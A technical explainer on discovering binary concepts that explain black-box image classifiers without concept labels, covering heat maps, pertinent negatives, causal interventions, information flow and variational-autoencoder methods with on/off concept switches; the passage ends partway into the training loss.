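# Discovering binary concepts that explain a black-box classifier, without concept labels

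## Binary concepts as explanations, and the tools for finding them

A binary-concept explanation accounts for a classifier's decision by naming properties that the input has and properties that it lacks. For example, a classifier (a trained model, usually a neural network) might receive an image of a handwritten capital and output one of the letters A to F. In *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021) explain an output of E by the presence or absence of three strokes. The letter has a bottom stroke, without which the classifier would output F, and a middle stroke, without which it would output C. It lacks a right stroke, which would change the output to B.

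A concept is a property of an input, above the level of single pixels or words, that a person could recognise, such as a stroke, a beak or a striped texture. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) represent a concept as a function that gives every input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). A binary concept uses only 0 and 1. An explanation is post hoc if it concerns a classifier that is already trained and stays unchanged. The alternative is to build a model that predicts through concepts from the start.

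Unsupervised discovery finds concepts without labelled examples of them, so nobody has to go through ten thousand letters marking which have a middle stroke. The search can still be guided. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) counts concept learning as completely unsupervised even when the task's own labels steer it, and a post hoc method can use the classifier's outputs in the same way. Supervised methods often need few labelled examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) test a trained network for a concept that the user defines with example pictures, and in one case 30 pictures per concept were enough. However, such a method can only test for concepts that somebody has thought of. Discovery can find others, but the user gives up control over which concepts it finds, which is why the survey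 rates them as less trustworthy.

### What a heat map leaves unexplained

A more familiar way to explain an image classifier is the heat map, also called a saliency or attribution map, which colours each pixel by its importance to the output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) makes one by hiding random parts of the image with masks, recording the classifier's confidence for each mask, and averaging the masks weighted by confidence. Pixels that tend to be visible when confidence is high come out bright.

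A heat map shows where the classifier found something useful, but the viewer has to work out what it found. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) points out that a highlighted golf ball could mean the classifier relied on the dimples, the round outline or both, because they lie on the same pixels. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heat maps for bird species usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, and the viewer has to guess whether the classifier used colour, texture or shape. If a map highlights the middle stroke of a letter E, it shows that those pixels matter, but not that the letter would be a C without them.

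Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from heat maps what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was correct. Testing each network on pictures without captions then showed approximately whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heat maps and rated the importance of both. Their ratings identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and they were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment covered only two kinds of heat map and three classes, so it doesn't show that all heat maps fail. Still, telling picture from caption is easier than the distinctions in the golf ball and bird examples, because the picture and caption occupy different parts of the image.

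A missing stroke is even harder to show on a heat map, because it has no pixels to colour. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) gives a medical example in which a classifier outputs "no tumor" for a brain scan. All pixels of the brain are equally important to that output, so they can't be ranked by importance. Some heat maps use negative values for evidence against a class, but only for evidence that is in the picture.

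### Why an absence needs a contrast class

Our E lacks a right stroke, but it also lacks a tail, a dot and countless other things that nobody would mention in explaining why it is an E. The missing right stroke belongs in the explanation because adding it would change the output to a particular class, B. B is the contrast class, the class that the input would receive if the concept were added or removed. Present concepts have contrast classes too (removing the bottom stroke gives F, and removing the middle one gives C), but an explanation can list present concepts without naming their contrast classes. To list absent concepts, it first needs some way of telling which ones matter.

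Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, made this the basis of a method. Their everyday example is Steve, the tall man with long hair who doesn't wear glasses. The glasses come up because Bob is also tall and long-haired and does wear them. In medicine, a patient with cough, cold and fever but no sputum or chills most likely has flu and not pneumonia. Doctors call the missing symptoms pertinent negatives. To find the pertinent negatives of an image $x_0$ that the classifier assigns to class $t_0$, the method searches for a small addition $\delta$ that makes the following quantity low:

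$$\max\{\,[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_{t_0} - \max_{i \neq t_0}[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_i,\; -\kappa\,\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Pred}$ is the classifier's list of class scores. The quantity falls as the highest-scoring rival class gains on $t_0$, and stops falling once the rival leads by $\kappa$, so the search gains nothing from a larger lead. Further terms penalise large additions and results that don't look like real data. For a handwritten 3, the search returned a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn the digit into a 5. The method identified 5 as the relevant rival from the classifier's scores, without anyone specifying it.

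However, the output is still a set of pixels for one image, and a person has to see that they form a line. The method also needs a way to represent "nothing there", which for white digits on black is a black pixel. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) object in *What is Missing?* that black pixels in a natural photograph can carry meaning, so they can't be treated as an absence of signal outside such data.

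Hesse and colleagues also found evidence that image classifiers rely on absences. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if inserting the concept lowers the neuron's activation. They took three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, collected the 100 images that most activated each neuron in a late layer, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the neuron least. Choosing the patch this way made some drop likely, but the drop in VGG19 is far too large to be explained by the damage that any pasted patch does. In a vision transformer, a network of a different design, the drop was slight (from −0.14 to −0.24). The patterns that lowered activation often came from closely related classes. Neurons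 important for Border Collies responded negatively to features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Hesse and colleagues inspected these cases by eye, so they are illustrations more than measurements, but they fit the idea that classifiers use absences as evidence against similar classes.

Their experiment with skin lesions shows what an explanation misses if it lists only the concepts that are present. In the training images, every benign lesion came with a colourful sticker-like patch and no malignant one did. The researchers trained a network with a penalty for treating the patch as evidence of "benign". It recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17% once they had added a patch to the images, because it still treated the absence of a patch as evidence of "malignant". Penalising this as well raised the 17% to 43%.

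### Outputs, gradients and activations

Explanation methods differ in how much access to the classifier they need. RISE needs only outputs, so it works on almost any classifier, but it takes many queries. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ran it with 4,000 masks, each of which requires one query. Output-only methods may be the only option for a commercial model accessed over the internet, because users commonly get neither activations nor gradients, and sometimes not even the probabilities behind the predicted output, according to *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024).

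A gradient shows, for every pixel at once, how a slight change in that pixel would raise or lower each class score. A method can use gradients to train a second model against the classifier without trying out changes blindly. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) requires class probabilities and their gradients, but no information about the layers in between. Other methods, including that of Kim and colleagues, read the internal activations, which are the values that a network's intermediate layers compute. The framework of Kůr and colleagues places concept discovery as a whole in such a layer.

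The names for these levels of access are not settled. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call their target a black box although it supplies gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) reserves "black-box" for access to outputs, and lists activations under grey-box access and gradients under white-box access. The broader usage is more convenient for concept discovery. Under it, a black-box classifier is one that a method explains from its outputs, with or without gradients, but without access to its inner layers.

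### Three demands on a concept

Tran and colleagues set three requirements for a useful set of binary concepts, and most of the difficulty is in meeting all three at once.

The method must be able to represent the concept. A model that describes letters only with continuous variables, such as slant, width and thickness, has no setting that means "no middle stroke". It needs a binary variable for whether the middle stroke is present, and separate variables for unimportant differences between middle strokes, such as length.

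The concept must also influence the classifier's output. Sky appears in most photographs of aeroplanes, so a method that looks for properties common among images classed as "plane" will find it, even if the classifier doesn't use it. A classifier that relies on wings and fuselage would give the same output if the sky were replaced with a hangar wall, so an explanation that cites the sky would be false. Another classifier trained on the same photographs might depend heavily on the sky. Telling the two apart requires changing the sky and checking whether the output changes.

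A person must also be able to understand the concept and learn something from it. Tran and colleagues imagine a concept that, when switched, replaces a whole E with a whole A. Its influence is as large as possible, since switching it always changes the classifier's output. But it shows only that the classifier tells E from A, which was already known, and not which of the many differences between the two letters changed the output. Unlike influence, understanding depends on the reader and can't be measured from the classifier, so methods have to use substitutes for it, such as a preference for concepts that alter few pixels.

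So meeting one of the last two requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Sky is easy to understand but may have no effect on the classifier, while the E-to-A swap has the full effect but explains nothing.

### The variational autoencoder

To test whether a stroke matters, one has to remove it without changing anything else, and the result must still look like a real letter. Crude edits to the input often fail to do this. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who is told that he would have got the loan if he had made a negative number of late payments. The classifier may approve such an input, but no such applicant exists. Like Tran and colleagues, they instead make changes with a generative model, which has learned to produce new examples that resemble its data.

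Both use the variational autoencoder, introduced by Kingma and Welling (2013) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and describes it with a short list of latent variables, numbers that each stand for some aspect of the data. An image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 1,024 numbers, might be reduced to ten. For each latent variable, the encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the model draws a value at random from the corresponding bell curve. The decoder then produces an image from the drawn values.

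Training adjusts both networks to make the following loss small, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\,]$$

The reconstruction term on the left is low when the decoder, given latent values $z$ drawn from the encoder's description $q(z|x)$, produces something close to the original image $x$. It is usually the squared difference between the two images, pixel by pixel. The term on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the encoder's description with the prior $p(z)$, a simple distribution fixed in advance, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For a single latent variable it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. This is zero when the encoder gives mean 0 and spread 1, which would convey no information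 about the image, and about 3.8 when it gives mean 2 and spread 0.1. Training therefore favors a precise description only where it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the larger divergence.

Without that penalty, the encoder could place each image's code far from all the others, and the decoder would not be trained on the codes in between. Changing a latent variable slightly might then produce noise. With the penalty, the codes lie close together in one region, and a value drawn from that region usually decodes to a plausible image. Gradients can't pass through a random draw, so the draw is written as $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where only the standard noise value $\varepsilon$ is random. This allows the encoder and decoder to be trained together.

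An explanation method then encodes an image, changes one latent variable, decodes, and gives the result to the classifier. A latent variable is a switch if it takes only the values 0 and 1 and adds or removes a binary concept. Decoding with each value of the switch gives a letter with the stroke and the same letter without it. The explanation can't cover anything the decoder reproduces badly, because the classifier responds to the decoder's images. A plain variational autoencoder's loss also has no term for strokes or the classifier, so training doesn't specifically favor devoting a latent variable to either, and data alone cannot determine one right set of variables.

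### Interventions and mutual information

Changing a latent variable by hand is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. Interventions are written $do(\ldots)$, so $p(y \mid do(C=1))$ is how often output $y$ occurs when an intervention sets concept $C$ to 1, while $p(y \mid C=1)$ is how often $y$ occurs among inputs that have $C$ without intervention.

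Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, show how far apart these can be. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data the network learned to ignore colour, and gave the same output for two images that differed in colour alone. Suppose for simplicity that the two orientations are equally common and the network makes no mistakes. Among green bars it outputs "vertical" 90% of the time. If someone repaints bars green regardless of orientation, it outputs "vertical" 50% of the time, and the same if they repaint them red. The measure that Goyal and colleagues propose is the difference between the two interventions,

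$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)],$$

where $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$. For colour it came out as zero. The method of Kim and colleagues, which relies on correlations in the network's activations, gave colour its maximum score of 1.0.

Repainting a bar is easy, but removing the cars from a street scene is hard. For such cases, Goyal and colleagues also use a variational autoencoder trained with concept labels. They warn that it can learn the correlations that the intervention was meant to break, and generate cars when it should generate bicycles. An intervention also assumes that one concept can change while the rest stay fixed, which is false when concepts are mutually exclusive.

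To compare concepts, and to train a model to prefer influential ones, a method needs a single number for influence. Mutual information is the usual choice in this line of work. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(S;Y) = \sum_{s,y} p(s,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,y)}{p(s)\,p(y)}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Suppose a switch $S$ is on half the time and the classifier has two possible outputs. If the output always matches the switch, knowing the switch removes all uncertainty about the output, so the two share 1 bit. If they agree 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, the remaining uncertainty is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits, so they share about 0.53. At 50% agreement they share nothing. Going from 90% to 100% agreement therefore adds nearly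 as much information as going from 50% to 90%.

Mutual information alone doesn't distinguish influence from correlation. In the experiment with the bars, colour and output agree 90% of the time, so their mutual information is 0.53 bits even though the network ignores colour. We can correct this by computing mutual information from interventions, with $p(y \mid do(s))$ in place of $p(y \mid s)$. The result is called information flow, and it is zero for colour. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that mutual information is generally a correlational measure, and that it equals information flow in their model because they assume the latent variables are independent of each other.

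Even information flow can miss a switch's effect when it is measured one switch at a time. For example, suppose a switch turns every E into an F and every F into an E, in a collection with equal numbers of both. It changes every decision, but half the outputs are E whether it is on or off, so its information flow and its average effect are both zero. Measuring several switches jointly can reveal the effect, provided that another switch records the original letter. Joint measurement also sets a lower limit on how many switches are needed to explain a classifier. Six equally common letters carry $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits of uncertainty and each switch can remove at most 1 bit, so fully explaining a classifier of the letters A to F takes at least three switches.

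## Generative causal explanations: a forerunner with continuous concepts

Tran and colleagues' binary concepts grew out of an earlier method by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, which describes the data with continuous latent variables only. The earlier method trains a variational autoencoder so that a few of these variables have a large effect on the classifier's output. The classifier's probabilities and gradients guide the training, so the method needs no concept labels.

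### Two groups of latent variables

The latent variables form two groups. Training encourages the $K$ variables in $\alpha$ to influence the classifier's output, while the $L$ variables in $\beta$ only need to help the decoder reproduce the data. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures of coloured shapes by colour. Ideally $\alpha$ comes to control colour and $\beta$ shape, so that only changes to $\alpha$ affect the output. *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (2024) makes a similar division with another kind of generative model. For a classifier of gender in face images, moustaches and lipstick belong in one code, and glasses and background in the other.

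O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume a causal graph in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both cause the image $X$, and $X$ causes $Y$. $Y$ is the classifier's output rather than the true class, since the aim is to explain the classifier, including its mistakes. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have the same position in the graph, and only training gives them different roles. They are independent because the graph has no arrow between them and no common cause. The model encodes this independence by giving each latent variable its own standard normal prior.

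### Why mutual information can measure influence here

Information flow, the version of mutual information that uses interventions, comes from Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*. For $\alpha$ and $Y$ it is

$$I(\alpha \to Y) = \int p(\alpha) \sum_y p(y \mid do(\alpha)) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(\alpha))}{\int p(\alpha')\,p(y \mid do(\alpha'))\,d\alpha'}\,d\alpha .$$

The fraction compares the probability of output $y$ after an intervention sets $\alpha$ to one value with its average probability over all such interventions. If setting $\alpha$ makes no difference to $y$, the two probabilities are equal, so the logarithm and the flow are both zero.

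To see why flow and mutual information coincide in this model, compare what happens to $\beta$ when we observe $\alpha$ and when we set it:

$$p(y \mid \alpha) = \iint p(y \mid x)\,p(x \mid \alpha, \beta)\,p(\beta \mid \alpha)\,dx\,d\beta$$

$$p(y \mid do(\alpha)) = \iint p(y \mid x)\,p(x \mid \alpha, \beta)\,p(\beta)\,dx\,d\beta$$

The first line contains $p(\beta \mid \alpha)$ because observing $\alpha$ may tell us something about $\beta$. The second contains $p(\beta)$ because setting $\alpha$ by hand doesn't affect $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent, the two distributions are equal, and information flow reduces to mutual information. The red and green bars violate this condition because their colour and orientation are correlated. The argument doesn't require the variables inside $\alpha$ to be independent of each other, so Tran and colleagues could later reuse it for correlated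 switches.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that the causal reading depends on these modelling decisions. The model draws latent values independently when it generates images, but the corresponding aspects of real data may well be correlated. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) assumes that its concepts are independent of everything else in the image, but expects this assumption to fail in more general settings. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, age and gender are correlated. If a model drew them independently, influence would be measured on a population with the wrong mix of ages and genders, even if every face looked real.

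The choice of measure is also open to dispute. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reject the average causal effect, on which Goyal and colleagues built their measure, because it registers only shifts in the mean. They cite *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), in which Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues do criticise the average causal effect but also find information flow unsatisfactory. In their counterexample, which works like the switch that swaps E and F, the output depends on whether two unrelated coin flips differ, and the information flow from either flip alone is zero.

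O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measure all of $\alpha$ jointly, which detects such a pair if both members are in $\alpha$, but not if one is in $\beta$. They considered a variant that would also detect the second case, $I(\alpha; Y \mid \beta)$, and proved that it equals $I(\alpha; Y) + I(\alpha; \beta \mid Y)$. The added term is large when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on each other among inputs with the same output. In their example of paintings at an auction, beauty and historical value may be unrelated in general, but a painting that sold without historical value is probably beautiful. They didn't expect their learned variables to follow this pattern, and kept the simpler measure.

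### Influence plus data fit

Training looks for the decoder $g$ that maximises

$$\mathcal{C}(\alpha, Y) + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(X)\big).$$

The first term is the causal influence, $I(\alpha;Y)$. The second is the data fit, for which the image experiments use the negative of the autoencoder's usual loss. Without this term, the decoder could raise the influence by producing images unlike any in the data. A higher weight $\lambda$ makes data fit count more relative to causal influence.

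The influence term can be written as $H(Y) - H(Y \mid \alpha)$, the overall uncertainty about the output minus the uncertainty that remains once $\alpha$ is known. For a classifier of handwritten digits, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues estimated it at every training step by drawing 100 random values of $\alpha$ and combining each with 25 random values of $\beta$. The decoder turned these into 2,500 images, and the classifier computed its probabilities for each. If the 25 images that share a value of $\alpha$ all receive the same confident output, then $\alpha$ determines the output regardless of $\beta$. If $\beta$ affects the output, the 25 outputs differ and the influence term falls, so training discourages $\beta$ from affecting the classifier even though the formula has no separate penalty for it. Training does not similarly discourage $\alpha$ from also controlling irrelevant aspects.

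This requires many classifier evaluations. Training took 8,000 steps, or 20 million generated images, for one explanation. A single graphics card was enough for the small networks in these experiments, but the number of evaluations would matter for a large classifier.

The user has to choose $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Start with no $\alpha$ variables and train for data fit alone, adding $\beta$ variables until the fit stops improving. This fixes the total number.
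2. Turn one $\beta$ variable into an $\alpha$ variable, and raise $\lambda$ until the data fit is close to its value from step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until the influence stops growing, and use the settings from just before that point.

Changing $K$ and $L$ shifts the relative weight of the two terms, so $\lambda$ must be readjusted. The procedure first meets a requirement on data fit, then increases influence as far as that requirement allows. The resulting number of variables is enough for the classifier as a whole, but it may differ from the number of concepts a person would list.

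### Two classifiers on a plane

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues worked out what the objective does in a case simple enough for geometry. The data are points on a plane, scattered around the origin equally in all directions, and the decoder is linear:

$$g(\alpha, \beta) = w_\alpha\,\alpha + w_\beta\,\beta + \varepsilon$$

Changing $\alpha$ moves the generated point along $w_\alpha$, changing $\beta$ moves it along $w_\beta$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\gamma$. The first classifier has a straight boundary. It gives class 1 the probability $\Phi(a \cdot x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $a$ is the classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary.

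By symmetry the two classes are equally common among generated points whichever directions the decoder uses, so $H(Y)$ is always 1 bit. Influence can therefore rise only if $\alpha$ makes the output more certain. For a given $\alpha$, averaging over $\beta$ and the noise gives

$$p(Y=1 \mid \alpha) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(a \cdot w_\alpha)}{\sqrt{1 + (a \cdot w_\beta)^2 + \gamma\,\|a\|^2}}\right).$$

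The output is most certain when the fraction is far from zero. For directions of fixed length, the numerator is largest when $w_\alpha$ is parallel to $a$, and the denominator is smallest when $w_\beta$ is perpendicular to it. For example, with a weight vector of length 3, directions of length 1, $\alpha = 1$ and negligible noise, the probability of class 1 is 99.9% when $w_\alpha$ is parallel to $a$ and $w_\beta$ is perpendicular. If we turn both directions by 45 degrees, the probability falls to 82%, partly because $\beta$ now also moves points across the boundary.

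Data fit also requires perpendicular directions, because the decoder otherwise can't reproduce data that spread equally in all directions. Perpendicular directions therefore suit both terms, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the same solution is optimal for every positive $\lambda$, in any number of dimensions.

They conflict for the second classifier, which outputs class 1 only if a point is both to the right of the vertical axis and above the horizontal one. Both latent variables now belong to $\alpha$. The influence term pushes both directions towards the same diagonal, up and to the right, instead of letting each variable control one condition. A rough calculation gives the size of the gain. If the two directions are perpendicular, the generated points fill the plane evenly and a quarter of them are in class 1, so $\alpha$ can remove 0.81 bits of uncertainty. If both directions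 lie along the diagonal, nearly all points meet either both conditions or neither. Half are then in class 1, and $\alpha$ can remove a full bit. The extra 0.19 bits come from no longer generating points that meet exactly one condition, although half the real data are like that.

With a small $\lambda$, the two latent variables therefore end up as near duplicates that represent a point as satisfying either both conditions or neither. As $\lambda$ rises, their directions spread from the diagonal towards a right angle. Data fit, not influence, separates the two conditions, so a set of concepts with more measured influence can be a worse explanation.

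### Digits and clothes

In the image experiments, the classifiers were small convolutional networks that took 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. The first classifier told handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. The selection procedure gave one $\alpha$ variable, seven $\beta$ variables and $\lambda = 0.05$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues then varied one latent variable at a time for test images. Changing $\alpha$ opened or closed the loops that distinguish the digits, which changed the classifier's output but not the slant or thickness. The $\beta$ variables controlled features such as slant and thickness, and changing any of them left the output the same. Four heat-map methods applied to the same classifier couldn't separate these features, because loops, thickness and rotation all affect the same pixels.

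The explanation of a classifier of the digits 1, 4 and 9 used two variables of each kind. As one of the $\alpha$ variables increased, the left branch of a 4 gradually extended until it closed the loop of a 9, while the stem stayed in place. A concept explanation should support statements such as "the digit is a 4 because its loop is open", and this variable comes close. But a person has to infer the statement from the series of pictures, and the variable has no natural value at which the loop counts as closed.

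The researchers used two $\alpha$ and four $\beta$ variables for a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats that was 95.2% accurate. Information flow to the classifier's output was large from the $\alpha$ variables and small from the $\beta$ variables. The researchers also encoded each image, replaced one latent variable with a random value, decoded the altered encoding and classified the resulting image. Accuracy dropped considerably when they replaced an $\alpha$ variable, but hardly at all when they replaced a $\beta$ variable.

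The same experiment provides an estimate of completeness, the share of the classifier's output that can be recovered from the concepts alone. The output, one of three classes, has at most 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and $\alpha$ shared about 1.49 bits with it, so at most 0.10 bits remained. The error rate of the best guess can't exceed half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so someone who knew only $\alpha$ could predict the classifier's output at least 95% of the time. This guarantee covers images that the decoder generates from random latent values, and may not hold for real garments if the decoder reproduces them badly.

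In another test, the researchers shrank the autoencoder from 64 filters per layer to 8, which left it too small to represent the clothes well. Changing an $\alpha$ variable still changed the classifier's output and changing a $\beta$ variable still didn't, but the generated pictures only weakly resembled the training images. So the division into relevant and irrelevant variables can look successful even when the pictures meant to explain it are poor.

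### Six letters

These classifiers had only two or three classes. With more classes, changing one variable can move different inputs to different classes, and then the user no longer knows what the variable stands for. This problem doesn't show up when the only classes are 3s and 8s, because any change of output leads to the other class.

Tran and colleagues found this when they applied the method to their classifier of the letters A to F. They used ten continuous latent variables, three of them in $\alpha$, and examined the one with the largest causal effect, which changed the bottom, middle and right strokes. Decreasing it until the output changed turned one D into a B and the D next to it into a C. Increasing it also turned letters of one class into letters of several others. On some As and Bs, it changed both the middle stroke and the shape of the right stroke, although the right stroke's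 shape did not affect the output. An explanation of the form "this is a D because the variable is high" would be of little use, since a lower value might mean a B or a C.

The comparison consists of pictures of one variable, chosen by researchers proposing a rival method, so it doesn't show how often such mixing occurs. But there is a good reason to expect it. Suppose $\alpha_1$ controlled only the middle stroke and $\alpha_2$ only the bottom one. We could replace them with $(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and have the decoder undo the mixing before it draws the letter. Each new variable would then affect both strokes. But the new variables would still be independent and follow standard bell curves, so the generated letters would have the same distribution and match the real data equally well. The variables' joint influence on the classifier would also be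 the same.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues aim only to separate what is relevant to the classifier from what is irrelevant, unlike methods that try to match each latent variable to one meaningful feature, such as a single stroke. A variable that mixes three strokes is compatible with that aim if all three matter to the classifier. The reshaped right stroke is harder to reconcile with it, because it is an irrelevant difference that ended up in $\alpha$. The objective allows this because it discourages relevant aspects in $\beta$ but not irrelevant ones in $\alpha$.

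A single continuous variable can also take the place of several. In principle, it could completely determine the classifier's output by running through A, B, C, D, E and F as it increases. It would then have the maximum possible influence without isolating any one stroke. A binary variable can't do this because it has only two values.

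## A generative model with on/off concepts and how it learns them

Tran and colleagues followed O'Shaughnessy and colleagues in training a variational autoencoder that both reproduces the data and influences the classifier. They replaced the continuous concept variables with on/off ones, changed how training estimates influence, and added penalties for concepts that are hard to interpret. They released the method as a preprint in 2021 and published it in 2022 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference.

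### A switch and a variant for each concept

The model has $M$ concepts. Concept $i$ has a switch $\gamma_i$, which is 0 or 1, and a concept-specific variant $\alpha_i$, a continuous variable for how the concept looks when it is present. The model multiplies the two:

$$\psi_i = \gamma_i \cdot \alpha_i$$

If the switch for the middle stroke is 1, $\psi_i$ equals the variant $\alpha_i$, whose value can make the decoder draw a longer or shorter stroke. If the switch is 0, $\psi_i$ is 0 regardless of $\alpha_i$, so there is only one way to represent a missing stroke. The global variants $\beta$, which have no switch, capture differences that belong to no single concept, such as the slant or width of the whole letter.

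For the classifier of the letters A to F, Tran and colleagues used three concepts with one variant each, and seven global variants. The decoder therefore receives ten numbers, as many as in the continuous model they compared it with. Statisticians call the distribution of the product of a binary concept and its variant "spike and slab", because it has a spike of probability at exactly zero and a broad slab over other values. Earlier models of this kind often have many such products, but Tran and colleagues use only a few because they assume that a small number of binary concepts is often enough to tell the classes apart.

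To encode an image, one network gives each concept a probability $\pi_i$ of being present, and another gives a mean and a spread for every continuous variable. The model samples all the values from these distributions, multiplies each switch by its variant, and passes the products and the global variants to the decoder.

For example, suppose an E has a long bottom stroke and a short middle one. The encoder might give the bottom, middle and right strokes probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.01, and the draws might be 1, 1 and 0. If the variants are 1.9, 0.8 and 1.1, the decoder receives $(1.9, 0.8, 0)$ along with $\beta$. Turning off the middle switch gives $(1.9, 0, 0)$, which should decode to a C with the same long bottom stroke. Turning on the right switch gives $(1.9, 0.8, 1.1)$, which should decode to a B.

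The E has no right stroke, so the 1.1 can't be a measurement of one. While a switch is off, its variant doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the loss mostly pulls the variant towards its prior. The added stroke is therefore typical, and the explanation means that this E would be a B if it had a typical right stroke. It doesn't cover unusual right strokes.

### Why "on" must stay away from zero

The multiplication causes trouble if $\alpha_i$ follows a normal distribution around zero, as latent variables usually do. The most common values are then close to zero, where $1 \cdot \alpha_i$ and $0 \cdot \alpha_i$ are almost the same. At exactly zero, the decoder receives the same input whether the switch is on or off, so it can't draw the stroke in one case and leave it out in the other. With a standard normal prior, 38% of values lie within 0.5 of zero, so the switch would often have little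 effect and couldn't reliably influence the classifier.

Tran and colleagues therefore use what they call a shifted folded normal distribution:

$$\alpha_i = |v| + \delta, \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

$\delta$ is 0.5 in all experiments. An "on" concept then has a value of at least 0.5, and about 1.3 on average under the prior, while an "off" concept has a value of exactly 0.

Neither step alone would keep "on" values away from zero. Shifting the bell curve by 0.5 without folding it would still leave 34% of values within 0.5 of zero, and folding without shifting would leave the original 38%. Folding also puts every "on" value on the same side of "off". Without it, a stroke whose variant moved gradually from −1 to 1 would pass through zero and disappear on the way.

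The gap lets the decoder draw different images for "on" and "off", but the decoder could still learn to ignore the variable. The influence term in the loss has to prevent that. Tran and colleagues use the same distribution for the global variants, although those aren't multiplied by a switch, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

### Training a switch with gradients

The encoder can learn almost nothing from a switch that is either 0 or 1. If $\pi_i$ rises from 0.80 to 0.81, the same random draw nearly always gives the switch the same value, so the gradient is zero. Rewriting the draw as $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ solves this problem for a normal variable, but not for a variable with only two values.

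During training, the model instead uses a relaxed Bernoulli variable, which can take any value between 0 and 1. It comes from *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduced continuous stand-ins for discrete random variables. For a random number $u$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the relaxed switch is

$$\gamma_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

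where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose $\pi_i = 0.8$ and $u = 0.3$. At a temperature of 1 the switch is 0.63, and at a temperature of 0.1 it is 0.995. At any temperature it exceeds 0.5 whenever $u$ exceeds 0.2, which happens 80% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the relaxed switch becomes an ordinary one. At any higher temperature, a small change in $\pi_i$ changes the switch slightly, and a gradient can pass through.

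*The Concrete Distribution* explains that the gradients are accurate for the relaxed problem but biased for the original one, where each value is exactly 0 or 1. In the relaxed problem, a middle stroke can be 63% present. With a variant of 0.6, that gives $\psi_i \approx 0.38$, which is inside the gap that the shifted folded normal was supposed to keep empty. Lower temperatures make such values rarer but also make the gradients noisier.

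### A loss with three parts

For a collection of images $X$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(x) + \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R(x)\big] + \lambda_{CE}\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(X).$$

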